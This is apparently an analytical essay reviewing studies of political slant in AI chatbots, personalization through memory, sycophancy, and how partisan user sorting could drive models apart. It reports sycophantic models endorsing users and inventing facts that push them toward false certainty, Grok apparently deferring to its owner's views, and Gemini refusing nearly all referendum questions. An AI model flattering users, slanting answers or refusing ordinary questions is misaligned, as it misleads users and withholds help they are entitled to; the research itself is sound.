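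The systems were less alike on actual ballots. Barmettler gave nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. He left Gemini out of the comparison because it refused almost every question in the main version of the test. Grok was an outlier, voting no on 45 of the 48 proposals, or about 94%. It rejected 91% of the proposals on which yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those on which yes was the conservative one, so siding with the right does not explain its results. Mistral's model also tended to vote against change. Llama approved 65% of the proposals, so it must have disagreed with Grok on more than half of them.

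Some pairs of models still agreed almost completely. The two that best matched the Swiss electorate matched it on 47 and 46 of the 48 votes, so they must have agreed with each other on at least 45. Barmettler acknowledges that the models might have remembered the results from their training data, although he found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release. The language used sometimes mattered more than which company made the model. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the votes, so two Swiss people using it in different languages could get opposite advice.

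In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used writing tasks instead of questionnaires. Before Sweden's 2026 election, they asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media captions and other texts about 107 policy propositions. Another AI model rated how far each text supported or opposed the proposition, on a scale from +2 to −2. The researchers averaged the ratings for each proposition and calculated the correlation between each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that two models' positions rise and fall together perfectly from one proposition to the next, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

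Claude's average correlation with the other five models was 0.822, and Gemini's was almost the same. Grok's was the lowest, at 0.627, mainly because of its positions on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22, clearly in favour, while the other models averaged almost zero. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83.

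Correlation does not measure how strongly models take a position. OpenAI's model had a fairly high average correlation of 0.773, but its positions were on average the furthest from those of the other models, because it usually wrote balanced text where others argued for the proposition. Some of that support may come from the prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral task is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which practically invites a supportive one. Such wording would not explain Grok's answers on gender, since Grok opposed a third legal gender but favoured repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The researchers had not yet finished checking the AI ratings against human ones.

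When a prompt explicitly asked for a text against a proposition, every model complied at least 97% of the time on average. The models therefore differ mostly in what they write by default. People who want to find out what to think are more exposed to a system's slant than people who already know which side they want, because the latter can get that side from any of the models.

### How both pictures can be true

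A forced choice between two options can turn a tiny difference into total disagreement. Suppose one model rates every Democratic candidate 52 out of 100 and every Republican 48, and another model does the reverse. They differ by only 4 points on each candidate, which is 99.8% agreement by Barmettler's formula, but they would disagree in every race if they had to name the better candidate.

Asking about 500 races adds little if a model's choice depends mostly on party, because each race then repeats much the same question. A questionnaire on wages, energy, immigration and foreign policy gives models many more chances to agree on one subject and disagree on another. But the Swiss questionnaire also forced models to choose, so forced choice alone cannot explain why Convovo found so little agreement.

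Sources probably explain part of the difference. The Swiss questions came with arguments for and against each policy, so the models all read the same material, whereas Grok and GPT found their own sources on American candidates. Models that search for their own sources can still agree, though. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which left-leaning policy positions led five AI models to recommend the same party, the Japanese Communist Party, because of the sources the models could reach. Models that search the same part of the web can make the same mistake, even if different companies built them.

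Convovo also compared only two models, which may be unusually far apart. In the Swedish study, the Grok and OpenAI models differed more than any other pair. An audit of Claude and Gemini might have found much more agreement. The toy model in the first section therefore needs a separate measurement of the distance between answers for each pair of systems and each kind of question. A large gap in voting recommendations doesn't imply an equally large gap in estimates of the unemployment rate.

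### Differences made on purpose

Companies can make their models' answers differ more. Rozado notes that developers can move a model to the left, the centre or the right by training it further on politically skewed data, at relatively low cost. They can also change the written instructions that accompany each question, which is quicker.

Grok is the best-documented example of how an owner's views can affect answers, though at first this may have been unintentional. The Decoder's *xAI says it wants to fix Grok 4* (2025) reports that in July 2025, users noticed Grok 4 searching for posts by Elon Musk, who owned its developer, xAI, before it answered questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its published instructions told it to look for sources representing all sides, and didn't tell it to consult Musk's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison thought Grok had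 probably inferred from its ownership that Musk's views were relevant. xAI then added an instruction telling Grok not to take its preferences on subjective questions from its developers' public statements, and promised to fix the underlying model. Developers can thus correct a slant with a few lines of text, and presumably introduce one the same way.

In the Washington Post results, Grok leaned left on many topics but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* points out that this position matched Musk's public stance, and suggests that someone deliberately altered Grok's answers on the subject. This is plausible, but the match doesn't prove it. Owners also don't always get the slant they advertise. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles,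 yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

An owner can also influence a system's answers by supplying the reference works it consults, as xAI could with Grokipedia, its AI-written alternative to Wikipedia. In Pressing Issues' *How Grok’s Demons Are Already Haunting the 2026 Election*, an interviewee complains that Grok can now cite Grokipedia, so that one of the company's AI products may support the claims of another. If Grok relied on Grokipedia where other systems relied on Wikipedia, any factual conflict between the two encyclopedias could carry over into the systems' answers. An auditor could test this by asking each system about entries that conflict and recording its answer and the source it cites.

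Governments can set limits for every AI company that operates in their territory. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". These rules seem to make little difference to how Chinese models answer questions about Western policy. The Chinese model DeepSeek was close to Claude and Gemini in the Swedish study and nearly as left-leaning as OpenAI's model in the Washington Post test. Barmettler found no relation between a model's country of origin and its position on the Swiss questionnaire.

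None of those audits concentrated on subjects that China censors, however. Barmettler writes that models reflect the ideology of their creators, with Chinese models favouring centralized government and Western ones liberal-democratic values, and cites two 2026 papers, one by Buyl and colleagues and one by Pan and Xu on political censorship in Chinese models. Censorship can affect which facts users learn more directly than such preferences do. If a model refuses to discuss the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, its users miss the event as well as an opinion about it. Refusals can also vary by language. Barmettler cites Urman and Makhortykh's finding that Google's earlier chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English.

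American politicians also put pressure on developers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that chatbots could split along ideological lines, and that pressure to please the government by making them more conservative would undermine trust.

### Facts, values and emphasis

Most of these audits measured differences in values. Two systems that recommend opposing candidates may agree on how both candidates voted and what they promised. Their users would get different advice but could still agree on the facts.

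Differences in emphasis, such as GPT's focus on healthcare and Grok's on immigration, are closer to the concern in the 2023 passage because they can leave two groups of users knowing different things. Either group could still accept the other's facts on hearing them. If this continued for years and the groups never shared what they had learned, they would have fewer facts in common, but the loss would be slower and easier to reverse than if the systems contradicted each other.

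Scoring answers as left or right can hide this distinction. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the Washington Post test conflict with scientific consensus, so an answer that presents both sides may treat a false claim as equally credible. An audit might rate that answer as balanced even though it made the user less certain of something true.

Questions with checkable answers are a better test of factual fragmentation. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) audited consumer models from six developers by asking them, in English and Spanish, about voting procedures and disputed election claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error.

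An error rate alone doesn't show whether users of different systems would disagree. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 36% of questions. If they make identical errors, their users will hold the same beliefs, including the false ones. If they are never wrong on the same question, they will contradict each other on 72% of questions. An audit of fragmentation therefore has to compare the systems' errors as well as count them.

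AI companies use the same sources for some basic election facts, which leaves less room for their systems to contradict each other. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *AI Election Policy* that OpenAI and Google both use live results from the Associated Press, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use or direct people to Democracy Works for voting procedures. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT includes information from Democracy Works about registration, deadlines and polling places. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how well these policies work. If they work as intended, ChatGPT and Gemini should give the same count to users who ask who is ahead on election night.

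## How one AI system answers different users differently

Two people can get different accounts of an election from the same AI system. In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and that he holds left-wing views on immigration. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could research the candidates using criteria he chose. A neighbour with other priorities would probably have learned different things about the same candidates.

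Johnson asked for this tailoring. It is more worrying when the user doesn't know about it, or when the system agrees with whatever the user already thinks.

### How an answer comes to depend on the user

A language model bases its reply on all the text it receives, so users can change the answer by mentioning their politics. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected more than 16 million answers from 12 models, adding statements such as "I am a Democrat" to some of the questions. An article about the study in the Polish magazine Polityka, *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, reports that the models kept to the facts but changed their arguments and the information they selected. On American healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasized wider access when the user was identified as a Democrat, and market solutions and lower costs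 when the user was identified as a Republican.

With custom instructions, a user writes a few lines about themselves in the settings, and the system applies them to every conversation.

Memory lets an AI system tailor its answers without the user having to restate their views. If someone argues about abortion with ChatGPT, the system might save a summary of their view. The model can then draw on that summary weeks later, when they ask about a Senate race in a new conversation. Because it has learned from human writing which opinions tend to go together, it may also infer what they think about guns or taxes. This can happen even if the user has never named a party, and they may not realize that the old conversation affected the new answer.

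Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory with invented users. One put gun rights above gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and worried about vaccination. Another held the opposite views, and a third expressed none. The researchers gave these views to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, through one feature or the other, and asked eight questions that did not mention them. After 20 messages opposing diversity programmes, ChatGPT had still not saved that opinion to memory, and the researchers had to tell it to remember.

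The answers differed most on priorities. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended secure borders and local efforts such as church programmes to the user with conservative custom instructions. The user with liberal instructions got climate action, universal education and human rights. Answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone, and the researchers found no link between a user's politics and the news stories ChatGPT selected.

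This study can't show how much of the difference was due to chance, because the researchers asked most questions only once for each version of a user, and ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. They also measured overlap in vocabulary by dividing the number of distinct words two answers share by the number that appear in either. With memory on, the conservative and liberal users' answers overlapped by 0.24 on average. The conservative user's answers under memory and under custom instructions overlapped by 0.23, so by this measure ChatGPT's answers to the same user differed about as much as its answers to users with opposing politics. The advice about borders looks partisan, but a convincing test would have to ask each question repeatedly.

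### The Princeton audit

Before the 2026 midterms, a Princeton team audited ChatGPT with 160 participants from Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent each question through the participant's account twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, whom to vote for, the current administration and local campaign events.

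Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the political slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). They saw the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. The questions were repeated to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the memory setting stays the same. Memory counts as having an effect only if answers with and without it differ more than answers in the same setting do.

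CITP Blog reports that answers with and without memory differed more than two answers in the same setting did. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, a 20% increase over the ordinary variation between answers. It was largest for local election news, where answers with and without memory were at least a point apart 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers in the same setting.

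Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Democrats' answers moved 0.11 towards the Democratic side and Republicans' answers 0.08 towards the Republican side, which pulled the two groups 0.19 apart. At about 0.1 points per 0.12 standard deviations, that is about 0.16 points on a scale that spans six points, a difference a reader would be unlikely to notice. In 19% of comparisons, the answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party, but in 14% it was at least a point further away.

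The table combines these results with those of the post-election follow-up audit of 167 users, which CITP Blog also reports. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if memory had no effect.

| Measure | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Extra difference in slant with memory | 0.12 SD (*p* < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (*p* < 0.001) |
| Shift towards the user's party | 0.10 SD (*p* < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (*p* = 0.07) |
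| Average distance from neutral | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Outright recommendations of a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

The evidence that memory changes the slant of answers is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's party. The shift towards the user's party was barely significant at the 0.05 level before the election and not significant afterwards, although the two estimates are close. The shift for Republicans was not statistically significant on its own. Answers to Democrats moved most on voting advice (0.24 standard deviations) and answers to Republicans on local news (0.31), but dividing the data by both party and type of question makes it more likely that some large differences will appear by chance.

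One measure, which candidate an answer named first, did not depend on the AI judges. When memory was turned on, the share of answers that named the Republican first fell from 56% to 48% for Democratic users and from 59% to 56% for Republican users. The drop for Republican users is the opposite of what partisan tailoring would produce, though it was small enough to be chance.

The difference in slant seems to come from emphasis. With memory on, ChatGPT's sources leaned no further left or right, and its tone towards each candidate stayed the same. Personalization doesn't explain the outright recommendations. The two made before the election both came with memory on, but afterwards there were 17 with memory on and 17 with it off.

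The answers given to Democrats and Republicans shared a slant much larger than the difference that memory added between them. On one set of news questions, the answers favoured the Democratic side by an average of more than 0.9 points, several times the gap due to memory. If the judges' ratings are right, users of both parties were mostly reading answers that leaned the same way.

The audit could still underestimate personalization. Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. Participants also sent questions worded by the researchers, and people who write their own may reveal their politics. The effect may also grow as accounts age. ChatGPT reported political conversations in the histories of 41% of participants before the election and 50% of those in the follow-up. The Princeton team calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the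 numbers may change. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT group studying the same question also thinks it is too early for definite conclusions about bias.

A small change to the toy model in the first section shows what an effect of this size could do. Suppose everyone uses one system, which gives group A the answer *a*<sub>A</sub> and group B the answer *a*<sub>B</sub>. The gap between the groups afterwards is

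(1 − *w*)(*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>) + *w*(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>).

The gap between two groups' beliefs grows only if the answers they receive are further apart than their beliefs already are. The Princeton gap in slant, 0.16 points out of six, is about 3 points out of 100. If the groups start 40 points apart and people move a tenth of the way towards their answers, the gap between them shrinks to 36 + 0.3 = 36.3 points. Treating slant as if it were a belief is crude, but personalization this weak would barely reduce how much a shared system brings people together.

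### Agreement

The toy model includes what people believe but not how sure they are. Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, can make people surer without changing their minds. It can happen without any memory of earlier conversations, because a user's question often reveals their opinion. Training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

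Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

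The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to do one or the other. Compared with criticism, endorsement made people feel more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes, and by 1.04 points in the real ones. It reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

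Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better, and were about 13% more willing to use the system again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They were also about private quarrels, where there is often no fact to check. But they show how one system could give two people incompatible accounts. If both sides of a quarrel asked it for advice, each might become more certain that the other should apologize.

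### Why careful reasoning may not help

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from what an agreeable chatbot tells her and can still become certain of something false. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps.

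1. The user voices an opinion. If she currently thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The system privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way, as a report of a rare allergic reaction might.
3. The system reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and may invent it.
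4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. She assumes that the system is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, she reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous once the reports against them outnumber those in favour by 12, since 1.5<sup>12</sup> is about 130.

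Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users of an impartial system almost never reached 99% confidence in a false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half became that confident in the false claim and half in the truth, depending on which opinion they first expressed. Even one sycophantic reply in ten measurably raised the share who became confident in the false claim. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies.

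Forbidding the system to invent facts reduced the problem without eliminating it, and the model's own numbers show why. Only 40% of facts support the false view, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A fully sycophantic system can therefore offer true support for the false view in 64% of the rounds in which the user voices it. When she voices the true view, she hears a fact against it only 16% of the time. If *p* is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports it is

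0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*).

This exceeds one half once *p* is above about 71%. Above that level, the reports tend to push her further from the truth, even though each one is accurate. An early lead of three misleading reports is enough to cross the threshold, since it takes her from 50% to 77%.

The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the system may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She was much safer. When the system invented facts, very frequent sycophancy harmed her less than moderate sycophancy because she could detect it. A sycophantic system that selected true facts misled her more often than one that invented them, probably because the selection is harder to spot.

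The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a newspaper or a doctor. A few impartial reports from such sources could stop an early run of bad luck from determining what she believes.

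### Enclaves and private errors

All the simulated users talked to the same kind of system and started with the same belief, yet some became certain that vaccines are safe and others that they are dangerous. This looks like fragmentation, except that no groups formed and each user's error came from her own conversation.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a system that invents examples to fit the user's current guess, and a user who treats them as independent evidence. The paper proves that individuals grow more and more confident, but on average the share of people who favour each explanation stays the same. If 70 people in 100 start out favouring one explanation and 30 another, the split will still be roughly 70 to 30 after they use the system, but nearly everyone will be certain.

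They tested the effect on confidence with a puzzle in which 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all the numbers were even. When the chatbot showed further sequences chosen at random, 29.5% found the rule. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 ran the game, 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random condition than any other, which may have affected the comparison, but the gap in success rates is large. Batista told NPR that voters could likewise leave a chatbot "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

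Whether a system that agrees with its users produces enclaves therefore depends mainly on where their first guesses come from. If Democrats and Republicans bring opposite beliefs about crime to the same sycophantic system, it may reinforce two groups that already exist. If the first guess is a personal hunch, the resulting error is particular to that person. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant, Eugene Torres, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A support organization, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations led people to outlandish beliefs. These people have lost touch with consensus reality, but they haven't joined an ideological enclave. Johnson's mixture of Republican loyalty and left-wing views on immigration is ordinary, but an assistant that tailored every answer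 to it would not move him towards either party's account.

Shared errors can harm collective decisions more than independent ones. Suppose 10,000 people estimate the cost of a flood barrier and each is typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average estimate will typically be off by 0.2%, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If they all make the same error, the average will be off by 20%.

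Private errors can do more damage than shared ones when people have to organize. If half the residents of a town think the flood risk is exaggerated, they form an enclave, with leaders who can bargain and might accept a smaller barrier. If every resident instead has a personal theory of why the river floods, there may be no majority for any remedy and nobody to negotiate with. Enclaves can solve collective action problems among their own members, such as paying for a campaign or turning out to vote, so they can also block everyone else. Isolated people can't easily block or build anything. Their mistakes are also harder to correct, because they attract fewer rebuttals than claims that a movement repeats in public.

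## Whether political groups choose different AI systems and drive them apart

Political sorting can affect people's beliefs only if they take political questions to AI systems, and few Americans say they do. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterm elections, and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. Most of these people wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues (76%) or whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate (71%). Only 40% of them, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

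Differently worded questions give higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for talking to friends, family or colleagues. The chatbot figure is almost twice Pew's, possibly because people overestimate what they will do. The figure is much higher when the question isn't limited to one election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 30 to 49 never use chatbots to learn about politics, so roughly half of that age group presumably do so at least occasionally.

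*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, while 13% get news from chatbots. The summaries come from whatever search engine people already use, so people have little occasion to choose an AI system by its politics. If Democrats and Republicans use the same search engine, they will often read answers from the same system.

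### Which products people use

Most Americans who use chatbots use ChatGPT. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and a March 2026 survey by Ipsos (2026).

| Product | Adults who ever use it | Adults who used it in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
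| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |

Grok and Claude, which partisans seem most likely to choose for political reasons, are the smallest of the six. Claude has grown, but Epoch AI's *Claude usage rose* (2026) reports a weekly share of only 4.3% in the latest of three survey waves. Chatbot users also use more than two products on average, since the shares in the first column add up to 113% of adults and only about half of adults use chatbots at all.

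Both parties' supporters rely mostly on the same products. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the ranking of products was consistent across political groups. If the parties were the same size, about 52% of ChatGPT's partisan users would be Republicans, which is close to an even split. ChatGPT is even more dominant in political conversations. According to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, 70% to 85% of people who asked an AI model about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Evertune sells data about AI products, and its figures don't separate users by party.

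People who work in politics appear to divide by party in their choice of AI system more than voters do. In a survey of campaign professionals, Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* found that Democrats favored Claude and Republicans favored ChatGPT, while Grok's users were nearly all Republicans. People who work in politics are few, but they write messages that reach many voters.

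Even if every Grok user were a Republican, sorting could do little to widen existing divisions. The 8% of adults who use Grok are about 16% of chatbot users. If they were all Republicans, and Republicans made up half of chatbot users, then 32% of Republican chatbot users and no Democratic ones would use Grok. In the toy model of the first section, a 40-point gap between the parties' beliefs would then grow only if Grok's answers were more than 125 points away from other chatbots' answers, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Sorting could matter more on a new question, where the parties start with the same average belief. If the answers were 60 points apart and users simply accepted them, a gap of about 19 points would open up.

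Republicans and Democrats could use an AI product at different rates without choosing it for its politics. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) shows that 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok. American men also vote Republican more often than women do, so Grok's users could be disproportionately Republican for reasons unrelated to politics.

Democrats and Republicans might also come to differ in whether they use AI at all. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Gottfried's survey found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, a gap that hardly existed two years earlier. So far, though, the two groups don't differ much in their use of ChatGPT.

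### Paying people to choose well

Experiments can test whether politics affects which AI system people choose when every system is equally easy to use. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on a companion experiment, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. 1,884 Americans evaluated outputs from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that rewarded accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either brand names or neutral labels, and either political or general-knowledge material first.

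Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one, even though the later task paid participants for accuracy. Many participants may have believed that the system closer to their own views was also the more accurate one, so the gap doesn't show that they gave up money for the sake of their politics.

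Overall, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. Values that Törnberg and colleagues derive from the experiment imply a rate of about 77% when participants saw brand names and 65% when they did not, so brands explain only part of this loyalty. The rest could come from habit, the quality of the answers or their political slant.

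It isn't clear that people want slanted answers. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers to political questions. Respondents also judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025, so Republicans who chose it then for its conservative reputation may not have got the slant they wanted. But Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred personalized chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed. People may judge a single answer differently from a chatbot they talk to regularly.

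### Choosing a fact-checker

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) examined which AI system people choose and how using it affects their trust in headlines. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Both also had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. In one of two experiments, 293 Americans chose a bot after seeing examples of each bot's sources, which included the Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right one. They rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, then discussed each headline with their bot and rated it again.

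Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. More than a third of conservatives chose the left bot, whereas only about a ninth of liberals chose the right one. Participants can't have chosen on political closeness alone, because moderates would then have split more evenly. Some may have considered one list of news outlets more reliable.

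People who chose the right-leaning bot got slightly less accurate verdicts. Across the two experiments, it labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning bot. For false headlines, the right-leaning bot was correct 85% to 91% of the time and the left-leaning bot 90% to 91%. He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines rather than whether participants could tell true from false, but their results give an idea of how much the lower accuracy would affect trust. When people had chosen their own bot, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in it by an average of 1.09 points on a five-point scale, and calling the headline false lowered trust by 1.02. Even with the largest difference in accuracy, 91% against 80%, users of the right-leaning bot would on average trust true headlines only about 0.2 points less.

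Correct verdicts improved both conservatives' and liberals' judgments of headlines but didn't bring the two groups to the same level of trust. Before the conversations, the groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After their bots had correctly confirmed these headlines, liberals trusted them slightly more than conservatives did. If one rating were picked at random from each group, the liberal's would be 17 percentage points more likely to be the higher of the two than the lower. For true headlines from fact-checking sites, this gap was 28 points before the conversations and 23 after. The researchers suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes may partly explain the remaining differences.

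In the other experiment, 412 people used both bots, one after the other. The bot's politics had little effect on how much its verdicts changed people's trust in the headlines. It mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side, where a politically distant bot raised trust less. So people who choose a system that shares their politics may still believe one that doesn't if they happen to use it.

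The bots in He and colleagues' study shared a model and often the same fact-checking sources, so they were unlikely to contradict each other. Commercial products can disagree more. On the social network X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity, an AI search product, and ask it to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two systems agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false.

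This is the closest real-world match to the 2023 scenario, since different parties consult different systems and sometimes get opposite answers to factual questions. But the posts were probably harder to judge than most things people ask about, because someone had already doubted them. In a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

### How sorting could make systems diverge

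If Republicans use one system and Democrats another, each company will collect feedback from different users. Törnberg and colleagues argue that training on this feedback could then drive the systems apart. That would give people a stronger reason to choose a system by party, which would drive the systems further apart. They call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral", and it requires three conditions.

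1. People's politics affects which system they choose.
2. Feedback from different audiences creates lasting differences between systems, including on questions that the feedback didn't cover.
3. People notice these differences enough for them to affect later choices.

The companion experiment provides evidence for the first condition. To test the second, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on opposing feedback. They used three open models: Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Mistral, with 7 billion, and GPT-OSS, with 20 billion. All are small compared with leading commercial models.

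The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and had the base model write eight answers to each. They simulated 50 users per question instead of collecting feedback from real ones. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer most popular among actual Democrats and rejected the least popular one, and a simulated Republican did the same with Republican opinion. The researchers trained one copy of the model on feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and another on feedback from the reverse. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

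The two copies then answered 160 new questions that also divide the parties. Averaged over five runs, the two Qwen copies chose different answers on 40.9% of these questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In every run for all three models, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For any one model, this result would occur by chance in all five runs only once in 32 attempts.

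Some of the divergence may come from random choices in training rather than from politics. Two copies trained on the same feedback might also disagree on some questions, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence that the audience mattered than the consistent direction of the divergence is.

The training also affected the copies' answers on subjects it left out. The researchers left one of four subjects, such as economic policy, out of the training at a time and tested the copies only on that subject. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions, and kept at least about two thirds of their political difference. Mistral's political difference carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's varied with the subject and the wording. Some tests were very small, with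 only eight questions on foreign policy.

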